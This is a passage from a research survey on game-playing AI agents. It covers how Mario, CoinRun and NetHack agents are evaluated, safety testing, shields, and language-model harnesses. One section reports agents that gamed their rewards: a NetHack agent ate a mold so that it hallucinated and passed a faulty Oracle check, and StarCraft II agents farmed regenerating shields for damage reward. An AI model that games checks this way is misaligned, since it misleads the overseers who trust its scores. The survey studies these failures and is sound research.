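The true single-attempt win rates almost certainly lie between the extremes, because generated levels vary in difficulty. For example, if the runner always won half of the levels and had a 3.5% chance on each of the rest, it would win about 52% of single attempts but still beat close to 64.8% of levels within ten attempts. The ranges are so wide that even the ranking of the agents is uncertain. An agent that plays less predictably can gain more from ten attempts than one that plays the same way every time, so the collector could have the higher reported win rate while the runner does better on a single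 attempt. The killer's drop at 50,000 levels could also be smaller or larger on single attempts than the reported drop.

Best-of-ten scoring suits purposes such as checking whether a generated level can be finished, which takes only one success, but it is a poor measure of reliability. If the agents made all ten attempts at every level, the simplest remedy would be to report the share of all 10,000 attempts that succeeded.

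CoinRun's best result was a 98.3% success rate on single attempts. At that rate, an agent would win 50 new levels in a row only about 42% of the time.

### Learning World 1-1

Ponnock and Ho reported win rates of 94.9% for a Monte Carlo agent and 76.4% for a deep Q-network, counting every game separately. The rates cover the last 500 of 10,000 games, on a single level that the agents had already played thousands of times. The design resembles the learning track that Togelius and colleagues ran in 2010.

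The level is a simplified copy of World 1-1, the first level of Super Mario Bros., on a grid of 212 by 14 tiles. Mario can stand still, step right or jump, but he can't move left. The agent can choose whether to move right during a jump. Every jump rises and falls in the same way, so the agent never has to decide how long to hold the jump button, which is a large part of the skill in the original game.

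The Monte Carlo agent uses a table instead of a neural network. For every situation the agent has encountered, the table holds an estimate of how much reward follows each action. After each game, the agent updates the entries for the situations that came up. The description of a situation includes Mario's column in the level, the nearby blocks and the enemies. On a different level, few of the entries would apply, and any that did could be wrong, since column 100, for example, might now be the edge of a gap.

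Ponnock and Ho attribute the table's advantage over the network partly to how each handles similar positions. A network applies what it learns in one position to similar ones, which in this level led to a cautious policy that avoided enemies. A table can store the best action for each position separately. Memorising works well when the level never changes, so the result doesn't suggest that tables would beat networks on unseen levels.

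Random moves also complicate the comparison between the two agents. Both agents made them throughout training, and in the last 500 games the rate was still 5% for the deep Q-network but only 1% for the Monte Carlo agent. A winning game takes roughly 190 steps, so the network would make nine or ten random choices in one and the Monte Carlo agent about two. A third of those choices would match the intended action anyway, but the rest could send Mario into an enemy. The network won 93.4% of its games on a version of the level without enemies, so the random moves can't have done much harm there. Their effect on the network's win rate in the full version is unknown, but testing both agents without random moves would settle this.

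The network's results also depended heavily on the reward. On the simplest version of the level, which had no enemies and no blocks to hit, it won only 10.6% of its games. Adding blocks made the level more complicated, but hitting a question-mark block earned a small reward, and the win rate rose to 93.4%. Ponnock and Ho think the network's stored experience without the blocks consisted mostly of deaths, with too few successes to learn from.

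They also cut the level into six segments and trained new agents on other arrangements. The Monte Carlo agent won 94.7% of its games with the segments in their original order, 89.0% on average with random orders and 48.5% with the order reversed. Four of the ten training runs on the reversed order ended with a win rate below 10%. The deep Q-network won about 76% of its games whatever the order. Every agent played the arrangement it had trained on, so these results concern how the order of obstacles affects learning, not how agents perform on unfamiliar arrangements.

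### Why neither study can be ranked against A*

Baumgarten's A* agent cleared all 40 unseen levels in 2009, and the best learned or evolved agent cleared eight. Comparing the collector's 85.5% with those figures does not show that learning has made great progress or that it still falls short of search.

One reason is the scoring rule. The 2009 agents had one attempt at each level. Clearing eight of 40 levels is a success rate of 20%, and an agent with an independent 20% chance on every attempt would get 89% under the best-of-ten rule, more than the collector. The real 2009 agent would probably have scored much lower, because some levels must have been easy for it and others nearly impossible. But the collector's result alone does not prove that the collector is better on a single attempt.

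The levels are different too, and those in the 2026 study would favour A*. Shu and colleagues used an A* agent to decide whether each new segment was playable, and rewarded their generator for segments that the agent could finish. As a result, the generator produced more ground and fewer gaps. They describe its output as "largely linear levels without dead-ends", made for one "rather predictable player". An A* agent should therefore clear nearly all such levels, and its score would partly measure how well the generator had adapted to it. Arimura and colleagues do not say which version of the generator they used, and they did not test an A* agent.

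The World 1-1 results are even less comparable to those of the 2009 competition, which tested whether an agent could play unseen levels using the full controls. Ponnock and Ho tested how well different algorithms learn one level with three actions. An A* agent with a perfect model of their simplified game might well find a winning path, but that would be little evidence of how it would perform in the real game or how the learned agents would perform on new levels.

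Arimura's agents play in the Mario AI framework, the same family of software that the competition used, so a direct comparison with the A* agent should be possible. The learned and A* agents would need to play the same new levels, with one attempt per level and the same time limit. The levels would have to come from a generator that doesn't use either agent to test its output. The scores would then measure the same thing, although only the A* agent would have a forward model.

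## Safety tests of learned Mario players

The win rates that Arimura and colleagues measured on new levels average over everything an agent meets on the way, so they don't show where it tends to die or how narrowly it escaped in the runs it finished. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) addressed this with a method from software testing. They used a simple search to find the dangerous places in a level, then started the agent there. They chose search partly because symbolic agents had done best in the Mario and NetHack competitions. Here a symbolic program helps to test a neural player instead of competing with it.

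### How the search finds dangerous states

The depth-first search plays the level in a simulator with only two actions, running right and jumping right. It follows one sequence of actions until Mario dies, then backtracks to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. It stops as soon as Mario reaches the flag, even if the route is clumsy. The successful route is the *reference trace*, and the states on it to which the search had to backtrack are the *boundary states*.

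The formal definition depends on *bad states*, in which Mario will die whatever he does next, even if he is still standing on solid ground. In a boundary state, Mario can still survive, but at least one action can lead to a bad state.

Suppose Mario stands on tile 0, and tiles 4 and 5 are a gap. Running takes him one tile forward and a jump takes him four. A low brick above tile 3 cuts short any jump from there, so he falls into the gap. The search always tries running first:

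1. It runs Mario to tile 3. Running on from there is fatal, and so is jumping, which makes tile 3 a bad state.
2. It backs up to tile 2, where it has already tried running. It tries a jump, and Mario lands safely on tile 6.
3. It continues from tile 6 to the flag.

Tile 2 is therefore a boundary state. Its test case is the sequence "run, run", which brings Mario there. The neural network then takes over for 40 steps, and the test fails if Mario dies within them. Because the game or the network may behave differently each time, the researchers run every test ten times. If Mario dies in four of the ten runs, the *failure frequency* is 40%.

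Two other kinds of test vary the starting point. Interval tests start the agent a few steps before or after the boundary state on the same route, for example on tile 1 or tile 6. Action-coverage tests go back $k$ steps and play every combination of $k$ actions before the agent takes over. With two actions and $k = 1$, the two tests at tile 2 are running from tile 1 and jumping from tile 1. The number of combinations grows quickly, and on level 1-2 the tests with $k = 2$ for the agent with the most actions did not finish in time for publication.

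In a game with chance events, trying an action once may not show everything it can lead to. The search therefore repeats each action

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

times, where $p$ is the probability of the rarest outcome and $c$ is the desired chance of seeing it. For $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, this gives 22 repetitions. The guarantee applies to one outcome at a time. If an action had ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repetitions would show all ten only about 30% of the time. Testers also need to know $p$, which is difficult if they can observe the game only from outside.

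### Fuzzing and unfamiliar states

An agent can survive the boundary states and still play badly when something unusual happens. To test for this, Tappler and colleagues used *fuzzing*, a software testing method that feeds a program many varied inputs to expose its faults. They altered copies of the reference trace's button presses by inserting, removing, replacing or appending short sequences. About a quarter of the time, they instead joined the beginning of one sequence to the end of another.

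They made 50 copies in each of 50 generations and gave each a fitness score:

$$F = 2f_{\text{new}} + 1.5\,r_{+} + (1 - |r_{-}|)$$

Here $f_{\text{new}}$ measures how many states the copy reached that no earlier generation had visited, $r_{+}$ is its positive reward and $r_{-}$ is its negative reward. All three are scaled to compare copies within a generation. Copies with higher scores were more likely to become parents of the next generation. The best copy from each generation went into the final collection of traces, which differ from one another but mostly make good progress.

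For a performance test, the researchers pick one of these traces at random, play its first 20 actions and let the network finish the run. They compare the total reward with that of the full trace, then repeat the procedure with the first 40 actions, the first 60 and so on. A network that reacts well to the screen can beat the traces, because they are fixed button sequences tuned to one level.

### The agents and their results

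The agents were double deep Q-networks, a variant of the deep Q-network that uses a second network to make its value estimates more reliable. They came from a public programming tutorial and took the last four screens in greyscale as input. The agents differed in the actions available to them.

| Agent | Available actions |
|---|---|
| Two-move | Run right fast, jump right |
| Basic | The same, plus moving slowly right and moving left |
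| Right-complex | The basic actions without moving left, plus pressing up and down |

Tappler and colleagues trained separate agents for levels 1-1 and 1-2 and tested each agent on the level it had trained on. They stopped training at 80,000 episodes because the agents had improved little since 40,000. Training took several days on a computing cluster, while the search took minutes and the fuzzing a few hours on a laptop.

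On level 1-1, every agent failed some tests of every kind. After 80,000 episodes, the two-move agent failed 10% of the simple boundary tests and the right-complex agent about 38%. The right-complex agent did best at the early boundary states, which it had practised most often because every training run begins at the start of the level. At two of these states, the interval tests exposed failures that the simple tests had missed, because the agent could handle the boundary state itself but not always the moments around it.

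All the agents were much less safe on level 1-2, which has more boundary states. The two-move agent was again the safest, but it failed almost every time at several boundary states.

The performance tests were also discouraging. On level 1-1, only the two-move agent with 80,000 episodes of training beat the fuzzed traces when it took over early in the level. On level 1-2, no agent matched the traces unless it took over very late in the level, after the fixed button presses had taken Mario past several of the dangerous places. More training did not always help. The two-move agent did better on level 1-2 after 40,000 episodes than after 80,000.

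Tappler and colleagues think that having more actions makes robust play harder to learn, particularly because moving left lets Mario reach many more situations. This is plausible, but the tests may also favour the two-move agent. The search built its route from the same two actions, so this agent could reach the boundary states in its own play. An agent that had learned to approach gaps slowly might never reach the edge at full speed, but the test would start it in that state.

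### Safety and reward

An agent that dies stops earning reward, so one might expect the safest agent to earn the most. The researchers used the simple boundary tests to compare the agents' ranking by safety with their ranking by reward.

| Level and training | Safest agent | Its reward compared with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1, 20,000 episodes | Basic | Lowest |
| 1-1, 80,000 episodes | Two-move | Highest |
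| 1-2, 80,000 episodes | Two-move | Highest |

The first row probably reflects how the tests define safety. An agent passes if it stays alive for 40 steps. The basic agent can do that by turning back from a gap, but the two-move agent cannot retreat.

Across all agents, four stages of training and all kinds of test, the correlation between failure frequency and reward was −0.7. Reward therefore accounts for about half of the variation in failure frequency, which makes it a useful but unreliable indicator of safety. If the rewards come from the tests themselves, part of the correlation is built in, because an agent that dies early has less time to collect reward.

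The penalty for dying was 25 points, five times the most an agent could earn in a single step. However, the agents discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a death 15 steps ahead counted for only about 5 points, apart from the progress it would cut short. The researchers suspected that the penalty was too weak for the right-complex agent, so they tried a reward that gave points mainly for finishing each of five segments of the level. This made the same penalty larger relative to the other rewards. After 20,000 episodes, agents with this reward failed more often than the original ones in every comparison but one. The rarer rewards may simply have made the game harder to learn.

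### What the tests can miss

The method needs a game that testers can reset and replay. Each test case is a list of button presses from the start of the level, and it is useful only if those presses bring Mario to roughly the same place every time. They usually do in Super Mario Bros., but a list of keys recorded in one NetHack dungeon would be useless in the next.

The tests also cover only the area around one route, and the order in which the search tries its actions affects which dangers it finds. In the example with the low brick, a search that tried jumping first would fall into the gap from tile 0, then from tile 1, and then jump successfully from tile 2. It would find the same route as the earlier search but produce different tests, because it would record tiles 0 and 1 as boundary states and leave out tile 2.

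Some tests may be impossible to pass. The simple and interval tests start on a route that led to the flag, so Mario can survive from there, at least if the game has no chance events. The action-coverage tests leave that route, and in the example, a jump from tile 1 takes Mario into the gap whatever the agent does afterwards. The researchers discard a test if Mario consistently dies before the agent takes over, but in the real game he may still be in the air when it does. Every agent then fails the test, so failing it is not evidence of poor play.

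Ten runs per test is also a small sample. By the zero-failure formula, a player that passes all ten could still fail up to 26% of the time. At one boundary state on level 1-1, the simple tests found failures, but the interval tests, which include the same test case, found none. The researchers attribute this to chance.

### Repairing the agents

The later *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) used the fuzzed traces for training as well as testing. It covered levels 1-1 to 1-4 and compared ordinary training with training that also used successful fuzzed traces as examples.

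| Level | Time to find a route by search | Training with fuzzed traces, including preparation | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 8 seconds | 21 hours | 25 hours |
| 1-2 | 153 seconds | 23 hours | 54 hours |
| 1-3 | 75 seconds | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| 1-4 | 18 seconds | 11 hours | 14 hours |

The search was thousands of times faster than training on most levels, but it produces only a fixed list of button presses. The examples helped most on 1-2 and 1-3, where ordinary training made hardly any progress. Ordinary training was quicker on 1-3 only because the agents died early, which kept the episodes short. One of the researchers also played and recorded 50 successful runs of each level. Agents trained on these runs did slightly better on three levels than those trained on the automatic examples, and learned faster on 1-3, so the automatic examples were nearly as useful as human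 ones.

The researchers then tried to repair the ordinary agents. They collected examples of successful play near the states where an agent had failed its tests and trained the network further on a mixture of these examples and its own play. On level 1-3, the first repair brought the failure frequency close to zero, but the agent still earned little reward because it was dying at a place that no test covered. A second repair, with examples from that place, raised the reward and kept the failure frequency low.

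On level 1-4, the first repair fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere and made the agents less safe overall. After the second repair, only one test still failed, in three of five runs. Another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training made the agents no safer on either level, and could make them less safe on 1-4. Repair clearly worked better than ordinary training alone, but the repaired agents had trained on examples from around the test states, so passing these tests is weaker evidence of safety than passing new ones would be.

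### Comparing agents through learned models

If an agent dies in a test, testers still have to find out whether it could have survived. *Differential testing* gives a partial answer by running two programs on the same input and comparing the results. If one agent survives a boundary state and another dies there, the second could have avoided dying. If both die, survival may be impossible from that state, or the agents may share a weakness.

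The same research group developed a way to compare decisions without replaying every alternative. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) starts with recordings of an agent's play and groups similar situations into clusters. An algorithm arranges the recorded sequences of clusters and actions in a tree, then merges branches whose continuations are statistically similar. This produces an *automaton*, a finite network of states in which each action has a known probability of leading to each next state. A program can use the automaton to calculate the chance of completing the task after any action, and so estimate how much worse an agent's choice is than the best alternative.

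The first automaton is usually inaccurate, so the method uses it to choose actions in the real environment, records what happens and learns an improved version. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, decisions based on the automaton earned at least as much reward as trained neural networks. The other trials were also simple control tasks, much smaller than a Mario level. The conference version of the paper, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), applied the method to differential testing of deep RL agents.

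Other researchers search for the failures of one agent. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a general tool for testing learned policies and describes how genetic algorithms and machine learning models can guide such a search. A guided search should find more of that agent's weaknesses than a fixed set of boundary states, but a fixed set makes it easier to compare agents.

*Learning from the Test* (2026) introduces Delta, which looks for catastrophic failures and for safe but suboptimal decisions. Delta treats the agent as a black box, so it can test a commercial system without access to its network. It assumes that the agent and the environment always behave the same way in the same situation, so each test needs only one run. This assumption excludes agents that choose their actions at random, like those of Arimura and colleagues.

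### Shields

Testing can reveal a fatal action in advance, but it does not stop the agent from taking it. A *shield* is a program that blocks unsafe actions during play. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute one. In the talk *Shield Synthesis for AI*, Könighofer (2019) presented a shield for Pac-Man and credited it to the 2018 conference version of that paper.

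In Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. Suppose he is at a junction with a ghost to the west, a dead end to the east and an open loop to the north. Going east is harmless for the next few steps, but the ghost can follow and trap him. A shield has to plan ahead, because one that only checked for immediate collisions would allow this move.

It does so by assuming that the ghosts always make the worst possible move for Pac-Man. A program starts with every state in which he is alive and removes those in which each of his actions could lead out of the set. This may leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The states that remain form the *winning region* $W$, from which Pac-Man can always stay alive. In state $s$, the shield then allows the actions

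$$\{a : s' \in W \text{ for every } s' \text{ that } a \text{ can lead to}\}$$

The dead end drops out of $W$ for the same reason that tile 3 is a bad state in the Mario example: a player there is still alive but may already have lost.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second kind works even with a network that is already trained. The shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield blocked.

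Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on other tasks. A simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one and learned faster. In Seaquest, a shield kept the submarine from ever running out of air or surfacing too early without divers, and its score stayed about the same.

These guarantees require a precise definition of what is unsafe and a model of everything relevant that the environment might do. The model can be rough. In an example with a 100-litre water tank, the model specifies only that an open valve adds between one and two litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. But if the real valve could add three litres per second, the tank might overflow despite the shield. The shield also needs accurate information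 during play. The Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth, air supply and number of divers directly from the emulator, while the network received only the screen image.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) reports a separate Pac-Man experiment with shields that use probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. The shields raised scores in every version of the game and win rates in most. With three or four ghosts, however, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded before he could finish the level.

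Most Atari games have no written model of their rules. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) therefore used the emulator to explore a limited number of steps ahead and blocked actions that led to a safety violation. They found that, without shields, the best available agents reliably met very few of the safety requirements, and every agent broke several critical ones. The shields made every agent safer on several requirements, but they cannot rule out dangers beyond the steps searched.

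More recent work tries to make the models easier to obtain. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) learns a model when part of the environment is unknown and computes the shield from that model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single command generates the model for a small grid world, and the program computes the shield once before training begins. Unlike a commercial video game, such a world has few states and explicit rules.

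A shield for Mario could simulate each jump to its landing and block those that end in a gap. It would need a forward model that runs fast, an advantage Baumgarten's planner also had in 2009. It would also need a separate rule to make Mario progress, because an agent can obey the rule against dying by standing still in a safe place.

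## Agents that earned the reward without doing the task

In two experiments, one in CoinRun and one in NetHack, agents played skilfully but didn't do what their developers wanted. The CoinRun agent's reward was correct, but an agent pursuing a different goal could also earn it in the training levels. In the NetHack experiment, the check for success was faulty, and the agent found a way to pass it without doing the task.

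### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin in its usual place at the far right. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

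This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified. If the agent had started falling into gaps when the coin moved, that would have been a failure of capability.

These failures are hard to count because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels, but it may have run past the coin in fewer, since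 some of those misses may be deaths or runs in which it got stuck.

The coin may have influenced the agent somewhat. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often.

### Why the reward fitted two goals

Let $R$ be a reward for touching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. In training, the coin was always next to the end wall, so for any run $\tau$ on a training level

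$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau)$$

Both rewards would be 10 if the agent cleared the last gap and reached the coin, and 0 if it fell. PPO would therefore have adjusted the network in the same way under either reward, however many levels of this kind it trained on. Which goal the network learned depended on which was easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues expect that to be the one with simpler features or more frequent rewards.

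The CoinRun agents that won 98% of new levels in the 2018 study may have learned to collect coins or just to run right. Testing on held-out levels doesn't reveal which they learned if the coin is in its usual place there too.

Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts of their agent's network, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. The estimate was highest at the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but this one went through it and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. Its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to associate the wall with reward.

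In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not established whether color or shape mattered, so neither choice was obviously correct.

### How much variety helps

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for it, and doing so in more levels helped further. In levels with a randomly placed coin, an agent earned nothing for reaching the end if it had run past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find them elsewhere.

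Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to that corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small area around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it does little to correct mistakes that occur only on rare levels. If the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the worst-case *regret* instead, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. On the unusual level, this agent's regret is the full 10 points, however rare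 such levels are.

The paper proves that an agent can misgeneralize even when its average reward is close to the best possible, but not when its worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible. In grid worlds, agents trained on randomly generated levels misgeneralized. Choosing levels by estimated regret worked better, but did not always produce the policy the theory requires.

The estimate of regret can also be wrong, because the best possible reward is usually unknown. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, describes a method called PAIRED that uses the gap between two agents' scores as the estimate. In a robot task, the program that set the difficulty seemed to distinguish between the two agents. It made the task harder for one and easier for the other, which widened the gap without producing useful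 training.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to identify the possible goals and let a person choose between them. Their program examined 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end of the level. After a person chose the coin and the agent trained further, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued both candidates without the person's choice. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

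### A reward from a language model's preferences

The NetHack experiment used a method called Motif. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, wanted to give a learning agent some common sense about which events in the game are promising. They built the reward in three steps:

1. They collected about ten million observations from games played by neural agents. NetHack shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "You find a hidden door."
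2. They asked Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to compare 500,000 pairs of messages and choose the one that suggested better play, or neither. The instructions favoured killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs.
3. They trained a small network to give each message a number $r$ that agreed with these choices.

The probability that the small network assigns to message 1 being the better one is

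$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the hidden door a score of 1.5 and the message "Thump!" a score of −0.5. These scores imply a 0.88 probability that the door is better. If Llama 2 also chose the door, the loss is only 0.13. If it chose "Thump!", the loss is 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

During play, a message earns nothing if its number is below the median. Otherwise it earns

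$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{r}{N^3}$$

where $N$ is how often the message has appeared in the current game. The second appearance is worth an eighth of the first and the third a twenty-seventh, so the agent gains little by causing the same event repeatedly. When the researchers left out this division, the agent got stuck trying to interact with objects that its available actions did not let it use.

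Llama 2's preferences provide a reward for events that often lead to something useful later, such as opening a door, but Llama 2 never chooses an action. An agent trained on this reward alone got a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score itself. It killed its own pet in 33% of games, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score.

### Meeting the Oracle on the first level

Klissarov and colleagues then combined the Motif reward with the reward from a standard task, finding the Oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The researchers multiplied the 50-point reward for finding her by 10 and the message rewards by 0.1, so one success was worth as much as 5,000 messages with a reward of 1.

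The agent succeeded in about 30% of games. Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%. But when the researchers watched it play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate. Other monsters now look like randomly chosen creatures.
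3. Find a monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks.
4. Wait until the monster looks like the Oracle. The software then records a success.

The check relied on how the nearby creature appeared on the screen, not on what it was. The agent would have attacked the monster in normal play, so it had learned to hold back specifically while hallucinating.

An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues therefore call the problem "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to unwanted behaviour together. The task reward hardly fits that definition, though, because the agent trained on it alone never succeeded. A simpler explanation is that the check was always faulty, and Motif produced the first agent that could survive long enough to exploit it. According to Dharna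 and colleagues, the Motif researchers also suspected that their reward had led the agent to rarer parts of the game.

Whether the agent found the trick also depended on the wording of the instructions to Llama 2. In another experiment, the researchers used instructions with nearly the same meaning, but asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty and called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". The agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, even though the faulty check was still in place. A training run without an exploit therefore does not prove that a check is sound.

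The researchers also fixed the check so that it counted a success only if the hero was not hallucinating. A Motif agent could still complete this version of the task, but less often.

### An ambiguous goal and a faulty check

| | CoinRun | Oracle task |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | The training levels fitted two goals | The check accepted a hallucination |
| Reward in training | High, and the agent did the task | High, but the agent did not do the task |
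| How the failure showed | Low reward when the coin moved | Only in the way the agent played |
| What helped | Levels that separate the two goals | A check that excludes hallucination |

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by the agent's score on its training reward. An agent that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly, while one that exploits a faulty reward scores well. A developer who looked only at scores would therefore notice the problem in CoinRun once the coin moved, but would mistake the Oracle agent's high score for a breakthrough.

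These failures need different remedies. The NetHack agent already played in a new dungeon every game, so more variety would not have fixed the check, which was faulty in all of them. In CoinRun, the reward for the coin was already correct, and a stricter check would have changed nothing. The Pong agent that watched its opponent's paddle had a problem like CoinRun's. The agents that stayed near the top of NetHack's dungeon to collect points were exploiting a poor measure of success.

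### Does a symbolic agent avoid these failures?

If a programmer makes the coin a planner's goal, the planner will search for a route to the coin wherever it is. It does not have to infer the goal from examples, so it avoids the ambiguity in CoinRun. But programmers also use substitutes for the real goal. Baumgarten's Mario planner aimed for the right edge of the screen, so it too would have run past a coin in the middle of the level. Anyone can read that goal in the code and change it, whereas Langosco and colleagues had to run experiments to find out what their network had learned. Symbolic agents that learn their rules can still pick up the wrong goal, as the readable decision trees in Pong did.

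Writing down the goal does not stop an agent from exploiting a faulty check. Suppose a planner had a good forward model of NetHack and used the original Oracle check as its goal. If a yellow mold were nearby and the Oracle many levels away, the shortest plan might well be to eat the mold.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case from 2002 that used a search and a written score but no neural network. Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, without the capacitors that normally set its rhythm. The score rewarded circuits for producing any output signal, for a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second and for a steady rhythm. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals looked stable during the two milliseconds of each measurement. Bird and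 Layzell did not foresee this solution, although they had written every part of the score themselves.

### Is the designer to blame?

These failures are partly the designers' mistakes, which may limit what they reveal about learning. The Oracle check should have used the creature's real identity, and nothing in the CoinRun agent's training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Both agents did what their training had rewarded, and one extra condition was enough to rule out the hallucination trick.

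Dharna and colleagues reply that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. They think developers should test a new reward repeatedly and not fully trust it even then. In one of their examples, agents fighting small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units had shields that recovered over time, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. In experiments without the extra reward for damage, the agents left the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

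The researchers chose the 26 accounts for being surprising, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. But telling designers to be more careful isn't enough, as the Oracle task shows. Earlier agents were too weak to reach either the real Oracle or the loophole, so testing the check with them would not have exposed the fault. Passing tests with weaker agents is therefore poor evidence that a check will work with a stronger one.

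## Language-model agents in NetHack and Super Mario Bros.

In the Motif experiment, Llama 2 compared messages from NetHack but never chose an action. Other researchers have had language models play the game directly. Some models also write code that plays for them or simulates the game, which makes it harder to classify the player as neural or symbolic.

### How a language model plays

A language model receives text, and sometimes images, and produces text. To play a game it needs a *harness*, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. One turn of NetHack usually goes like this:

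1. The harness turns the screen into text: a map drawn in characters, the hero's health and hunger, the inventory and the latest message.
2. It adds instructions, a list of permitted actions and some record of recent play, then sends everything to the model.
3. The model replies with an action such as "north" or "pray", often after writing out its reasoning.
4. The harness finds the action in the reply, presses the key and sends the new screen.

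A language model's weights normally do not change during play, so anything it needs from earlier turns must be in the text it receives or in a file it can open.

Large language models have probably learned many of NetHack's conventions from their training text. This gives them one advantage over the neural agents of 2021, which had no good way to use the facts in the game's wiki.

### BALROG and its measure of progress

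BALROG is a set of games for testing language models, and its NetHack task has become the usual one. Its standard agent receives the last 16 observations and has no other tools. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *BALROG*, measured progress from records of human games instead of points. For each dungeon level, they estimated how likely a human who got that far was to go on and win. They did the same for each experience level, the hero's rank, which rises mainly through killing monsters. As *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* sets out, an agent's progress is the larger of the two estimates:

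$$\text{progress} = \max\big(p_{\text{depth}}(d),\ p_{\text{experience}}(x)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the deepest dungeon level the agent reached and $x$ is its highest experience level. Starting at level 1 in both counts as 0%, and winning counts as 100%. As a made-up example, suppose that 2% of the human games that reached dungeon level 8 ended in a win, as did 5% of those that reached experience level 9. An agent that reached both levels would score 5%, the higher of the two percentages.

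That agent doesn't have a 5% chance of winning, because humans who reach level 8 have mostly collected armour and weapons on the way and know what to do next. An agent that rushes down the stairs with a weak hero gets the same credit, even if it dies on arrival. The progress score therefore measures how far an agent gets, though it tracks winning more closely than points do.

When BALROG was new, the best language model averaged about 1.5% on NetHack, and several models played BALROG's games worse when they received images as well as text. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the best episode on BALROG's leaderboard had scored 20.61%. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, achieved that score in one of five independent games. The figures can't be compared directly because 1.5% is an average and 20.61% is the best of several attempts.

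### Does Mario wait?

NetHack is turn-based, so a model has unlimited time to choose each move, but Super Mario Bros. normally keeps running while the model decides. In early 2025, Hao AI Lab at the University of California San Diego had language models play Mario in real time. *People are using Super Mario to benchmark AI now* (TechCrunch, 2025) reported that models that reason at length before answering did worse than models that answer at once, because the reasoning models took seconds to decide. In the software of the 2009 Mario AI competition, a sprinting Mario covers about 34 tiles in two seconds, roughly three times as far as an agent could see ahead.

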